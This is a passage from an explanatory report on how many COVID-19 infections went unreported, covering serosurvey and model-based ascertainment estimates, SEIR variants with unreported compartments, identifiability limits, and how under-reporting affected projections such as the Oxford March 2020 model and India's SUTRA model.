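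Serosurveys suggested a higher ascertainment rate. Reese and colleagues' total means that 16% of Americans had been infected by the end of September. But Wiegand, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Estimated SARS-CoV-2 antibody seroprevalence trends and relationship to reported case prevalence*, found antibodies in only 8.0% of people in late October and early November. That is about 26 million people, so even the 6.9 million cases reported by the end of September would be 26% of infections. Fading antibodies can explain part of the gap but probably not all of it, because the largest national correction that García-Carreras and colleagues found would raise 8% only to 13%. The serosurvey also used blood left over from routine medical tests, and those patients may have differed from the general population. The true ascertainment rate up to September 2020 was probably between 13% and 30%.

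In *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020*, Chitwood, Russi and colleagues (2022) used both cases and deaths to estimate infections. They estimated that the typical state detected 13.2% of infections from March to May 2020, that the national rate ranged between 24% and 35% from September to the end of the year, and that 22.4% of infections were detected over 2020 as a whole. A separate simulation, described in the National Science Foundation's *Study Estimates that One in Three Americans Had COVID-19* (2021), produced a detection rate of 22%.

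These annual figures are compatible with Reese and colleagues' 13%, because so many infections came late in the year, when a larger share was reported. Chitwood and colleagues estimated that 28% of Americans, or about 93 million people, had been infected by 1 January 2021. Subtracting Reese and colleagues' figures leaves about 40 million infections and 14 million reported cases for the last three months, which means about 35% of infections in that period were reported.

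Chitwood and colleagues defend their estimates by showing that, across states, the estimates correlated more strongly with hospitalizations and deaths than CDC's serosurveys did. The correlation with deaths is weak evidence, because the researchers had fitted their model to deaths. Hospitalizations are a better test, and their correlation was 0.62 with the model's estimates and 0.41 with the serosurveys.

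For later periods, Wiegand and colleagues divided the increase in the share of people with antibodies by the increase in reported cases per person. They found 2.8 infections per reported case in the winter of 2020–21, 2.3 in the summer of 2021 and 3.1 in the winter of 2021–22. The table shows these ratios as ascertainment rates, along with the earlier estimates.

| US infections | Share reported | Source |
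|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 March 2020 | 1.4% | Perkins and colleagues |
| Up to 18 April 2020 | 11% | *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* |
| Up to 30 September 2020 | 13% | Reese and colleagues |
| September to December 2020 | 24–35% | Chitwood and colleagues |
| Winter 2020–21 | 36% | Wiegand and colleagues |
| Summer 2021 | 43% | Wiegand and colleagues |
| Winter 2021–22 | 32% | Wiegand and colleagues |

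The methods differ, so small changes between rows mean little, but the large rise in the share of infections reported during 2020 followed the expansion of testing. The decline in the last row coincided with the Omicron wave and the spread of home tests, whose results often never reached a health department. The actual decline was probably larger, because reinfections of people who already had antibodies did not raise the share of people with antibodies but could still add reported cases.

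### Differences between places

The share of infections that were reported varied even more between places than over time. Up to 3 September 2020, it ranged from 8% in Connecticut to 71% in Alaska, and from 5% in Italy to 99% in Qatar, according to *Estimation of the fraction of COVID-19 infected people*. Half of the 50 countries with the most confirmed cases were below 20%. Italy and Connecticut had large first waves when tests were scarce, which lowered their percentages for the whole period. The figure for Qatar is hard to believe, because tests miss some infections and some people without symptoms never get tested.

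Children's infections were the most likely to go unreported, according to Reese and colleagues. Wiegand and colleagues found that by February 2022, 75.7% of Americans under 18 had antibodies from infection, compared with 32.7% of those aged 65 or over.

### How many infections never cause symptoms?

Estimating total infections by scaling up symptomatic cases requires an assumption about what share of infections are asymptomatic. Early estimates varied widely. Perkins and colleagues used 43% and tested alternatives of 18% and 74%, each from a different study. Our World in Data cites a range of 10% to 70%. CDC later assumed 5% to 24% for people under 65 and 5% to 32% for older people, which is consistent with Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues' 19%.

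Studies that didn't follow people up overstated the share of infections that were asymptomatic, because they included people who developed symptoms later. Suppose a survey finds 100 infected people, of whom 19 never develop symptoms and another 31 develop them a few days after the test. Without follow-up, the study would report an asymptomatic share of 50% instead of 19%. The error is largest when an epidemic is growing quickly, because more of the infections are recent.

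The total depends heavily on the assumed share of infections that are asymptomatic. Reese and colleagues' 44.8 million symptomatic illnesses imply 55 million infections if 19% are asymptomatic and 90 million if half are. The ascertainment rate would then be 12% or 8%, respectively, and only 15% even if no infections were asymptomatic. Of the 46 million infections missing from their case count, about 38 million, or 82%, caused symptoms, the same share as in the Toronto data.

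## How do unreported infections change a projection?

Unreported infections barely change a forecast for the next few weeks if the share of infections that are reported stays constant, because reported cases then grow at the same pace as infections. They matter much more over several months, when the outcome depends on how many people are still susceptible. If the share reported changes, even a one-week forecast can be wrong, because an increase in testing looks like an increase in infections.

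### A model with reported and unreported infections

Li, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, extended the SEIR model by splitting infectious people into a reported group, Iʳ, and an unreported group, Iᵘ. For a single city of N people, leaving out travel, the equations in Li and colleagues' February 2020 preprint are

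dS/dt = −βS·Iʳ/N − μβS·Iᵘ/N

dE/dt = βS·Iʳ/N + μβS·Iᵘ/N − E/Z

dIʳ/dt = αE/Z − Iʳ/D

dIᵘ/dt = (1 − α)E/Z − Iᵘ/D

S and E are the numbers of susceptible and exposed people. When the latent period ends, a share α of exposed people join the reported group and the rest join the unreported group. The table defines the parameters and gives their median estimates for the two weeks before China shut down travel from Wuhan on 23 January 2020 and for the 11 days after.

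| Parameter | Meaning | 10–23 January | 24 January–3 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Ascertainment rate | 14% | 65% |
| β | People whom a reported person infects per day if everyone is susceptible | 1.12 | 0.52 |
| μ | Contagiousness of an unreported person relative to a reported one | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Z | Average latent period | 3.7 days | 3.6 days |
| D | Average infectious period | 3.5 days | 3.1 days |
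| R | Reproduction number | 2.38 | 1.34 |

The full model linked 375 Chinese cities by daily travel. Li and colleagues estimated travel before the shutdown from location data for the 2018 Lunar New Year season, matching the dates to the 2020 holiday. For travel after the shutdown, they used a 2020 mobility index to justify cutting travel to and from Wuhan by 98% and travel between other cities by 80%. They ran many simulations and repeatedly adjusted them towards the daily case reports from each city. Many combinations of α and μ give the same reproduction number, so they used the spread between cities to distinguish these combinations.

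An estimated 86% of infections before the shutdown went unreported (interval 82% to 90%). The infection rate among foreigners evacuated from Wuhan supported this estimate. People with unreported infections were an estimated 55% as contagious as those with reported ones (46% to 62%). The estimate of total infections nationwide was much less certain, at 16,829 (3,797 to 30,271). The 801 reported cases used in the fit are only about 5% of that total, rather than the 14% implied by the share unreported, because reports lagged behind a fast-growing epidemic.

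These estimates also show who was spreading the virus. The reproduction number is the sum of a reported and an unreported part:

R = αβD + (1 − α)μβD

A reported person infects βD, or about 3.9 people, and an unreported person infects μβD, or about 2.1. Of every 100 infected people, the 14 reported ones infect about 54 others and the 86 unreported ones infect about 184. Unreported people cause 184 of the 238 new infections, or 77%.

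Li and colleagues give two higher figures. In the abstract, they attribute 79% of reported cases to unreported people. This seems to come from a simulation in which unreported people infected nobody, which reduced reported infections by 78.8%. That reduction measures how much smaller the outbreak would have been after two weeks, not the share of transmission. In the main text, they attribute 86.2% of all infections to unreported people, but the formula gives that result only if unreported people are as contagious as reported people. The simulations began with unreported infectious people and no reported ones, which may have raised the figure.

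Whichever figure is right, isolating reported cases would not have been enough to stop the epidemic from growing, because the reproduction number would still have been 1.84 if reported people had infected nobody. By the same calculation, unreported people caused only 21% of transmission after the shutdown, mainly because far fewer infections went unreported. Li and colleagues advise caution about the later estimates because testing and behaviour were changing daily.

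### Why a constant ascertainment rate cancels out

Suppose infections rise from 10,000 to 13,000 in a week. If half are reported, cases rise from 5,000 to 6,500, and if a tenth are reported, they rise from 1,000 to 1,300. Both counts grow by 30%. In general, if infections grow at a rate λ from a starting value of x,

reported cases = α × x × e^(λt)

so α changes the height of the curve but not its growth rate. The delay between infection and report shifts the curve but does not change this result.

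The reproduction number is also unaffected if the count misses the same share of new and earlier infections. A renewal model estimates it by dividing new infections by a weighted sum of earlier ones, so the missing share cancels. Goldwasser and colleagues' method therefore requires an outside estimate of the ascertainment rate only if that rate changes.

Unreported infections add uncertainty to estimates of the reproductive number, Rt. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* warns that standard methods assume every infection is observed, so their intervals are too narrow. If 100 people are infected and each has a 10% chance of being reported, the count could easily be 7 or 13 instead of 10. A method that assumes the count is complete would treat a rise from 7 to 13 as real growth. In simulations, *Simulation-based inference of the time-dependent reproduction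 number* found that ignoring this randomness made the intervals too narrow, so the true value fell outside them more often than it should have.

### How many more cases before the peak?

The ascertainment rate stops cancelling out once many people are immune. Suppose a region of a million people has reported 50,000 cases so far, and its reproduction number is now 1.3. The epidemic peaks when the reproduction number reaches 1, which happens once 23% (1 − 1/1.3) of the people who are still susceptible have caught the virus. Therefore

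further reported cases before the peak = α × S × (1 − 1/R)

where S is the population minus 50,000/α.

| Share of infections reported | Infected so far | Still susceptible | Further infections before the peak | Further reported cases before the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 | 950,000 | 219,000 | 219,000 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 900,000 | 208,000 | 104,000 |
| 25% | 200,000 | 800,000 | 185,000 | 46,000 |
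| 10% | 500,000 | 500,000 | 115,000 | 11,500 |

Suppose two regions have the same case count and growth rate, but one reports half of its infections and the other reports a tenth. The first would report about 104,000 further cases and the second about 11,500. Most of this ninefold gap arises because the second region reports a fifth as large a share of its future infections. The rest arises because fewer people there are still susceptible. Actual future infections differ less than twofold, so the error is smaller for a hospital planner who needs to know how many people will fall ill than for someone forecasting the official count.

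Over a few weeks, the ascertainment rate matters much less. Suppose the region reports 1,000 cases this week and each generation of infections takes a week. Next week, it will report 1,300 cases at either ascertainment rate. In the fourth week, it will report about 2,800 if half of infections are reported and about 2,400 if a tenth are. That difference is small compared with the usual error of a four-week case forecast.

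A model that ignores unreported infections also underestimates how contagious the virus is, as Trejo and Hengartner (2020), in *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data*, show. If the true transmission rate is β and a fraction p of infections is observed, fitting an ordinary SIR model to the official count gives

estimated rate = β × S / [(1 − p)N + pS]

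The estimate is nearly right at first, when S is close to N, but is too low later, as people become immune. In the example with a tenth of infections reported, half the population is still susceptible, so the basic reproduction number is 1.3/0.5, or 2.6. A model that treats the reported count as complete would estimate 1.3/0.95, or about 1.4.

Trejo and Hengartner warn that this error could lead officials to declare an epidemic under control too early. For the rest of the current wave, however, the same model would project too many cases. It would project another 219,000 reported cases instead of 11,500, because it overestimates how many people are still susceptible.

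These projections assume that behaviour stays fixed, immunity lasts, everyone mixes evenly and the ascertainment rate stays constant. Fixed behaviour is the least realistic assumption. If people reduced their contacts by 23% tomorrow, the reproduction number would fall to 1, whatever the ascertainment rate. Uneven mixing would probably bring the peak forward, since people with many contacts tend to catch the virus early, and their immunity then slows its spread more than an average person's would. If immunity fades, people become susceptible again and the wave can last longer.

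Some people may have been immune before the epidemic began, and *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* subtracts them from S as well. If 10% of the region's population had been immune at the start, the projection with half of infections reported would fall from 104,000 to 92,000.

### When the ascertainment rate changes

A change in testing affects the apparent growth rate directly:

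growth rate of reported cases = growth rate of infections + growth rate of ascertainment

Suppose infections are flat and the ascertainment rate doubles from 10% to 20% over 28 days. Reported cases then grow by ln 2 / 28, or 2.5% a day. With a generation interval of seven days, the reproduction number appears to be 1.19 when it is really 1. A forecaster who extended the trend for another 28 days would predict another doubling, which would happen only if the ascertainment rate reached 40%.

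The change in China was larger. Li and colleagues estimated that the share of infections that were reported rose more than fourfold around the time of the Wuhan shutdown. A model that assumed this share was constant could have shown infections accelerating just as transmission was slowing.

A sudden change in testing causes a large but brief error in the estimated reproduction number. Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, simulated an epidemic in a million people and changed the chance that an infected person got a test. When the chance changed abruptly, the estimate was wrong by up to a factor of two. The error faded once the cases being compared all came from after the change. A gradual change produced a smaller error that lasted longer.

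The share of tests that are positive can help detect such errors, but a fall in that share can have different causes. Testing may be finding more mild infections, which distorts the growth rate, or laboratories may be testing more uninfected people, which does not distort it. Pitzer and colleagues also found that a change in reporting delays biased the estimates while barely changing the share of positive tests.

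A simple correction is to subtract the growth rate of testing from the growth rate of cases, as *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* does. This works if doubling tests doubles the share of infections found. But *Benchmarking the Covid-19 pandemic across countries and states in the USA* found that, from week to week, cases grew less than proportionally with testing. Suppose infections are flat and tests double in 28 days, but the share of infections found rises by only 50%. Reported cases then grow by 1.4% a day, and subtracting the 2.5% daily growth in tests makes infections appear to fall by about 1% a day.

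Changes in testing can also shift the reported peak. Infections barely change around their true peak, so reported cases keep rising if testing is detecting a growing share of them. When that share is falling, reported cases peak while infections are still growing. Carletti, Fanelli and Piazza (2020), in *COVID-19*, used daily deaths as a guide to the true course of the first wave. They concluded that Italy's reported peak came nearly a month after the true one because testing had expanded, and that Germany's came too early because testing had slowed.

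The German conclusion is weak because the model has no delay between infection and death, while deaths actually peak weeks after infections. Reported infections would therefore peak before deaths even if testing never changed. For Italy, allowing for the delay would place the true peak even earlier.

A limit on testing can hide growth completely. Suppose laboratories can confirm at most 10,000 cases a week, and weekly infections grow from 20,000 to 30,000, 45,000 and 67,500. The official count stays at 10,000 while the share of infections counted falls from 50% to about 15%. Navas and Vergara-Hermosilla, in *On the dynamics of the Coronavirus epidemic and the unreported cases*, suggest checking such a plateau by increasing testing substantially. If the count then jumps, the limit probably caused the plateau.

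### When a positive test changes behaviour

So far, a higher ascertainment rate has changed only what the official count shows. But people who test positive may isolate, which slows the epidemic itself. Navas and Vergara-Hermosilla analyse a model, developed by Liu, Magal, Seydi and Webb, in which reported people infect nobody and unreported people remain as contagious as they were during incubation. Its equations imply

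R₀ = τS₀ × [incubation time + (1 − α) × time infectious after incubation]

where τ is the transmission rate and S₀ is the initial number of susceptible people. If both periods last a week, raising α from 20% to 60% cuts the reproduction number by 22%. That would turn a value of 1.2 into 0.93, so a growing epidemic would shrink. Reported cases could rise at first, as testing found more infections, and then fall because there were fewer infections to find.

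Deng, Xing and colleagues (2021) simulated this effect for Guam in *Impact of insufficient detection in COVID-19 outbreaks*, assuming that everyone who tested positive isolated perfectly and at once. When the daily chance of detecting an infected person without symptoms rose from 7% to 16%, the projected total of reported cases fell by 97%, from about 40,000 to 1,160. The real effect would be smaller, because tests take time and not everyone isolates. In the million-person example, by contrast, better ascertainment increased the number of reported cases still to come.

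### If asymptomatic people are less contagious

Modellers usually choose the transmission rate to match the observed growth, so if unreported people infect fewer others, reported people must infect more. Lower contagiousness among unreported people therefore doesn't necessarily slow the projected growth, but it does change how much isolating reported people can reduce transmission. The table uses Li and colleagues' reproduction number of 2.38 and ascertainment rate of 14%, and varies only μ.

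| Contagiousness of unreported people (μ) | Their share of transmission | R if reported people infected nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 2.05 |
| 0.55 | 77% | 1.84 |
| 0.33 | 67% | 1.60 |
| 0.10 | 38% | 0.91 |

The value of 0.33 is close to the relative contagiousness of asymptomatic people in Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues' review. Li and colleagues' unreported group also included people with mild symptoms, so a higher value is plausible for that group.

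Deng and colleagues instead estimated that people without symptoms were 1.18 times as contagious as people with symptoms. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Deng and colleagues' group without symptoms includes people who will develop them later, and contagiousness is highest shortly before symptoms begin. In their preprint, Li and colleagues also considered only values of μ between 0.2 and 1, so they could not have found that unreported people were more contagious than reported people. The 1.18 estimate is uncertain, because two other rates that Deng and colleagues fitted lie outside the ranges they say they searched.

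### If asymptomatic people are contagious for longer or shorter

The length of time for which asymptomatic people are contagious does affect a projection. If they pass on the virus sooner, each person needs to infect fewer others to produce the same growth. Park, Cornforth and colleagues (2020), in *The time scale of asymptomatic transmission affects estimates of epidemic potential*, express this as

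1/R₀ = z × δₐ + (1 − z) × δₛ

where z is the share of all the infections an average person causes that comes from asymptomatic people. The terms δₐ and δₛ are the averages of e^(−λ × generation interval) for asymptomatic and symptomatic people, so a longer interval makes δ smaller. The table applies the formula with Park and colleagues' values: growth of 1/7 a day, a symptomatic generation interval averaging 8 days and z of 50%.

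| Average asymptomatic generation interval | R₀ | Asymptomatic share of transmission during growth | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 days | 2.0 | 59% | 51% |
| 8 days | 2.5 | 50% | 60% |
| 14.4 days | 3.1 | 38% | 68% |

All three epidemics grow at the same speed at first. A modeller who assumed that asymptomatic people had the same generation interval as everyone else would project a peak at 60% infected in all three cases. That projection is too high if the asymptomatic interval is shorter and too low if it is longer. The asymptomatic share of transmission differs from 50% because infections that happen quickly make up more of the current total in a growing epidemic.

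*Inferring the reproduction number using the renewal equation in heterogeneous epidemics* found that if asymptomatic people have the longer interval, the simple estimate of the reproduction number is too low when cases are rising and too high when they are falling, so it is too close to 1 in both cases.

The date on which a lockdown appears to have worked can also depend on how long asymptomatic people are assumed to be infectious. In a model of Santa Clara County, *Visualizing the invisible* estimated that the reproduction number fell below 1 on 28 March 2020 if they were infectious for 3.25 days, on 1 April for 6.5 days and on 8 April for 13 days.

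## Can case counts alone show how many infections were missed?

Case counts alone usually cannot show how many infections were missed. A large epidemic with little testing can produce the same official count as a small epidemic with a lot of testing, and in the first weeks the death count does not help distinguish them either. In March 2020, one model fitted the UK's first deaths both with 36% of the population already infected and with 68%. Random fluctuations in a case count contain some information about missed infections, but too little to be useful in large national counts.

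### When two epidemics produce the same count

A parameter is identifiable if the data could determine a single value for it. *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* (Gallo, Frasca and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes structural from practical problems with identifiability. The problem is structural if different values produce exactly the same data, because even perfect records could not distinguish them. It is practical if the data are so similar that ordinary noise hides the difference.

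*Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* (Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen, 2026) shows that not knowing what share of infections is reported can cause the structural problem. Suppose region A has a million susceptible people and reports 10% of infections. Region B has 200,000 susceptible people, starts with a fifth as many infected people and reports 50% of infections. Suppose also that an infectious person in B is five times as likely to infect any particular susceptible person. B then always has a fifth as many infections as A but reports five times the share, so the two official counts are identical throughout.

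The current reproduction number is also the same in both regions, and Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen prove that it can be determined from the count even when the ascertainment rate is unknown. The count is not enough to determine the basic reproduction number or the number of susceptible people.

Outside knowledge can help distinguish the two regions. If both have a million residents, 800,000 people in B must have been immune before the first case, which is implausible for a new virus. A modeller who assumes that everyone was susceptible at first can, in principle, work out the share of infections that were reported from the point at which immunity slows the growth. But this slowdown comes late in an epidemic, and people who stay at home also slow the growth.

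Gallo and colleagues used a model in which health authorities can count symptomatic and recovered people but not asymptomatic ones. They set the asymptomatic share of new infections at 86% and changed the unknown parameters by 30%, in the combination that would affect the countable groups least. The curves for those groups barely moved, but those for asymptomatic and susceptible people shifted substantially. A close fit to reported cases is therefore weak evidence that a model estimates unreported infections correctly.

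This problem was the main reason predictions for Wuhan varied so widely, according to an analysis cited in *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020).

### The same early counts, different futures

Korolev (2020), in *Identification and estimation of the SEIRD epidemic model for COVID-19*, tested whether adding deaths to the data solves the problem. In a simplified version of the model, while almost everyone is still susceptible, the cumulative totals are approximately

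reported cases = α × I₀ × (e^(λt) − 1) / (R₀ − 1)

deaths = f × I₀ × (e^(λt) − 1) / (R₀ − 1)

where α is the ascertainment rate, f is the infection fatality rate, I₀ is the number of infectious people at the start and λ is the growth rate. Both α and f appear only multiplied by I₀. If I₀ doubles while α and f halve, neither total changes.

Korolev simulated three epidemics with an R₀ of 5 that are indistinguishable for about 60 days.

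| Epidemic | Infections reported | Infections that are fatal | Exposed and infectious people at the start | Start before first data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 2 of each | 1 day |
| 2 | 10% | 0.5% | 4 of each | 1 day |
| 3 | 8% | 0.4% | 2 of each | 9 days |

All three epidemics produce 20 reported cases for every death. That ratio is visible in the data, but calculating the ascertainment rate from it requires knowing the fatality rate. In the long run, the first epidemic kills about twice as many people as either of the others.

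*A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl* finds that new infections and deaths together identify every parameter of a SEIR model, but this result requires a complete count of new infections, which no country had.

When Korolev fitted the model to early data from California, the results depended heavily on the number of people assumed to be exposed at the start. With one exposed person, the model gave about 50,000 people infected on 22 March 2020 and more than 150,000 deaths in the long run. With 30, it fitted the data equally well but gave 1.6 million infected and fewer than 5,000 deaths.

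The optimistic fit is not credible because it implies too low a fatality rate. With an R₀ of about 5 and no change in behaviour, almost everyone in the model eventually catches the virus. Fewer than 5,000 deaths among California's roughly 39 million people would mean a fatality rate of about 0.01%, whereas estimates from places with larger outbreaks were 0.5% to 1%. California's case and death counts alone could not distinguish the two fits.

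Assuming that every infection was reported did not help. Korolev's estimate of R₀ for California fell from about 5.1 to either 4.2 or 2.9, depending on the starting numbers, and the model fitted the data less well. Projected deaths rose from about 150,000 to more than 600,000 because the model applied the death rate among reported cases to everyone who would catch the virus.

Iceland tested a nearly random sample of its population. When Korolev matched the model to the number of active infections estimated from that sample for 21 March, the range of projected deaths shrank more than fourfold.

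### How wide is the range under weak assumptions?

In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) calculated every infection rate consistent with a few weak assumptions. They assumed that positive tests are always right and that 10% to 40% of people who test negative have been infected. They also assumed that untested people are no more likely to have been infected than tested people, since most places tested mainly people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person.

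Let T be the share of the population tested and p the share of those tests that are positive. The limits on any one date are then

lowest share infected = T × [p + 0.1 × (1 − p)]

highest share infected = p + 0.4 × (1 − p)

The lower limit assumes that no untested person has been infected. The upper limit assumes that infection is as common among untested people as among tested people. The table gives the results for 6 April 2020.

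| Place | Population tested | Tests positive | Possible share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% |
| New York State | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% |

About 0.7% of New Yorkers had tested positive, so testing could have detected anywhere from about 1% to almost 90% of the state's infections. Without the assumption about untested people, the possible share of New Yorkers infected would have spanned at least 98 percentage points.

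The upper limits depend heavily on how often negative tests are wrong. Even if every test in Italy had been negative, the upper limit would still have been 40% of the population. Assuming that at most 10% of people who tested negative were infected would lower Italy's upper limit from 51% to 27%. Manski and Molinari acknowledge having no firm basis for a precise error rate.

Manski and Molinari argue that reporting a single estimate is "misguided" when the assumptions behind it are poorly justified. A range from under 1% to over 60% is little help to someone planning hospital beds, but it can still show that a claim is wrong. In Italy, 12.5% of people with a confirmed infection had died, while the highest fatality rate consistent with the assumptions was 8.6%. They saw no credible basis for narrowing the ranges with stronger assumptions, so they called for random testing instead.

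### The Oxford model of March 2020

The best-known example of this problem is a model that researchers at the University of Oxford posted on 26 March 2020. Lourenço, Paton and colleagues, in *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread highlight the immediate need for large-scale serological surveys*, fitted an SIR model to the first 15 days of recorded deaths in the UK and in Italy. They calculated total deaths by day t as

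deaths(t) = N × ρ × θ × z(t − ψ)

where N is the population and z is the share infected so far. The delay from infection to death, ψ, averages 17 days. The share of people at risk of severe disease is ρ, and θ is the chance that severe disease kills them, about 14%. Multiplying ρ by θ gives the infection fatality rate. Nobody knew ρ, so Lourenço and colleagues tried several values.

| R₀ | At risk of severe disease | Implied fatality rate | UK infected by 19 March | Italy infected by 6 March |
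|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 1% | 0.14% | 36% | 60% |
| 2.75 | 1% | 0.14% | 40% | 64% |
| 2.25 | 0.1% | 0.014% | 68% | 80% |

All three versions closely reproduced the UK's recorded deaths. If the fatality rate is ten times lower, the same number of deaths implies ten times as many infections, and an earlier start to the epidemic is enough to produce them. With an R₀ of 2.25 and an infectious period of 4.5 days, infections grow tenfold in about eight days. In the UK fits, reducing the share at risk from 1% to 0.1% moved the start about six days earlier.

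Lourenço and colleagues acknowledged how much the answer depended on ρ and called for antibody surveys to settle it. They also tried values of 3% and 10%, which left more people susceptible. The 10% version implies a fatality rate of 1.4%, close to the 1.2% that Recchia and colleagues' figures imply for the UK in 2020. Yet their summary stated that the epidemics had already produced "significant levels of herd immunity in both countries". That conclusion followed from assuming a low ρ, so the fits could not establish it.

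Later deaths ruled out the most extreme version, with a fatality rate of 0.014%. At that rate, about 9,400 people would die if everyone in the UK were infected once, but the country had recorded 75,346 deaths by the end of 2020. At a rate of 0.14%, about 80% of the population would need to have been infected to cause that many deaths.

Serosurveys ruled out infection on that scale. Even in New York City, after one of the world's worst first waves, only about 20% of people had antibodies in early May. Recchia and colleagues estimated that the UK had 6.4 million infections in 2020, equal to about a tenth of its population. This is far below the Oxford model's lowest estimate, that 36% had been infected by 19 March.

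Chen, Flegg and colleagues (2021) argue in *Levels of SARS-CoV-2 population exposure are considerably higher than suggested by seroprevalence* that antibody surveys missed many infections. But fading antibodies are unlikely to justify the Oxford figures, because surveys in the spring of 2020 took place only weeks after the first wave, and even the Abbott test typically detected infections for at least 19 weeks.

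Manski and Molinari's upper limit of 51% for Italy on 6 April also conflicts with the Oxford model's 60% to 80% a month earlier. The conflict is weaker evidence, because a swab test cannot detect a past infection. If most Italians had already recovered, more than 40% of those who tested negative could have been infected earlier.

### What random variation reveals

Case counts can contain more information than their general trend. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, show that the ascertainment rate is identifiable in a simple model of an infection that keeps circulating at a low level. The expected number of infections each week is

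expected infections = ν + φ × last week's infections

where ν is the number that come from outside the area. If each generation of infections takes exactly one week, φ is the reproduction number. The actual number varies randomly around the expected one, following a Poisson distribution, and each infection has the same chance α of being reported.

If every infection is reported, the correlation between one week's count and the next, known as the autocorrelation, equals φ. Random gaps in reporting weaken it. Let V be the variance of the true weekly infections divided by their mean. Slater and Bebeziqi's formula then becomes

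observed autocorrelation = φ × αV / (αV + 1 − α)

Suppose φ is 0.8 and 40% of infections are reported. In the simple model, V is 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8. A V of 100 requires another source of variability.

| Step | V = 2.8 | V = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| αV | 1.1 | 40 |
| αV + 1 − α | 1.7 | 40.6 |
| Observed autocorrelation | 0.52 | 0.79 |

An analyst who ignored unreported infections would estimate a reproduction number of 0.52 in the first case, which is far too low, and 0.79 in the second, which is almost right. The bias therefore matters most for small, noisy series, such as weekly counts from a small district. When counts are large and have big waves, the random gaps in reporting are tiny by comparison.

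In the simple model, the same distortion reveals the ascertainment rate. If ν is 5, the area averages 25 infections a week and reports 10. The reported counts have a variance of 17.1 and an autocorrelation of 0.52. A fully reported series with that mean and autocorrelation would have a variance of only 13.7, so the excess shows that cases are missing. The exact calculation is

φ = (1 − 10/17.1) / 0.52 = 0.8

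α = 1 − (17.1/10) × (1 − 0.52/0.8) = 0.4

But excess variance can also have causes other than missing cases, such as a few people who each infect many others. Slater and Bebeziqi note that the ascertainment rate can become unidentifiable if the model allows for extra variability and for infections that influence the count for more than one week. A fully reported series can then have the same mean, variance and autocorrelation as one that is missing 60% of its cases.

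Even when the simple model is correct, the calculation needs a lot of data. In simulations, Slater and Bebeziqi found that estimates made this way varied too much to be useful for reconstructing an epidemic, and some estimates of φ from short series were negative. The formulas also apply only when φ is below 1, so they do not describe a growing COVID-19 wave. Large counts make the calculation harder still, because as the bias shrinks, so does the clue to how many infections were missed. When V is 100, the analyst would have to tell an autocorrelation of 0.79 from one of 0.80.

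### Why dividing by the reporting rate doesn't work

Slater and Bebeziqi show that dividing every count by the reporting rate does not repair the estimates, even when the analyst knows that rate. In the example, where 40% of infections are reported, dividing by 0.4 restores the average of 25 infections a week. The autocorrelation stays at 0.52, because multiplying every count by 2.5 cannot change it.

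If the analyst divided the case counts by the fraction of infections reported, they would still estimate a reproduction number of 0.52 instead of 0.8, and would conclude that 12 infections a week came from outside the area instead of 5. The variance of the resulting weekly estimates would be about 107, compared with 69 for the true infections, because dividing also magnifies the noise from random reporting. Dividing is reasonable for estimating total infections over a long period, but not for estimating how one week's infections lead to the next's.

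Slater and Bebeziqi instead estimate the infections and the reporting rate together. For rotavirus, a common childhood stomach infection, they estimated that 27% of cases in the German state of Saarland were reported, with an interval of 21% to 36%. This roughly agreed with an earlier study. When they assumed complete reporting, they attributed too few cases to local transmission and too many to infection from elsewhere.

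Slater and Bebeziqi also reconstructed COVID-19 infections in England around the winter of 2020–21, using reported cases and the number of tests. Their national estimates generally agreed with those of the Office for National Statistics, except at the January peak, but did not match the REACT swab survey. When they modelled nine regions separately and added REACT's results, the estimates largely matched REACT. They think the regional detail made more difference than the survey data, but they did not report a regional version without the survey. The English results therefore do not show that case counts alone would have been enough.

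## Did models that included unreported infections forecast better?

Including unreported infections did not by itself make case forecasts reliable. The SUTRA model included them but failed to predict India's second wave, partly because it greatly overestimated how many people had already been infected. Other models that included unreported infections fitted past case counts or matched an antibody survey, but neither result shows that they predicted future cases better than simpler models.

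### India's projection of October 2020

In 2020 the Indian government asked a committee of scientists, chaired by the engineer Mathukumalli Vidyasagar, to build a national model of the epidemic. The committee's model divided infected people into those with significant symptoms and those with few or none. Vidyasagar explained in *SUTRA* (2021), a talk to Indian actuaries, that models of this type assume the official count includes everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

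On 18 October 2020 the Covid-19 Supermodel Committee announced that the epidemic had passed its peak, provided that people kept taking precautions. India had reported 7.49 million cases by then, according to Tandon's *India can control Covid-19 by early 2021 with current safety protocols*. The table gives the February 2021 totals projected in the committee's *National Supermodel of COVID-19 with Projections*.

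| Precautions from October 2020 | Projected total by February 2021 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6 million |
| Reduced | 13.7 million |
| Unchanged | 10.5 million |
| Strong | 9.2 million |
| Stronger | 8.3 million |

The projection that assumed unchanged precautions was close to what happened. India had reported about 10.7 million cases by 27 January 2021, and daily cases kept falling until mid-February.

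The model projected reported cases accurately, but its estimate of unreported infections was less convincing. It implied that 14% of Indians had antibodies at the end of August, while a national survey found about 7%. The committee still put the share at about 30% in mid-October, according to The Week's *COVID-19 peaked in September, should taper off by February 2021* (2020). In a country of 1.38 billion people, 30% means about 55 infections for every reported case. The survey may have missed some infections, but the twofold gap suggested that the model's estimate might be too high.

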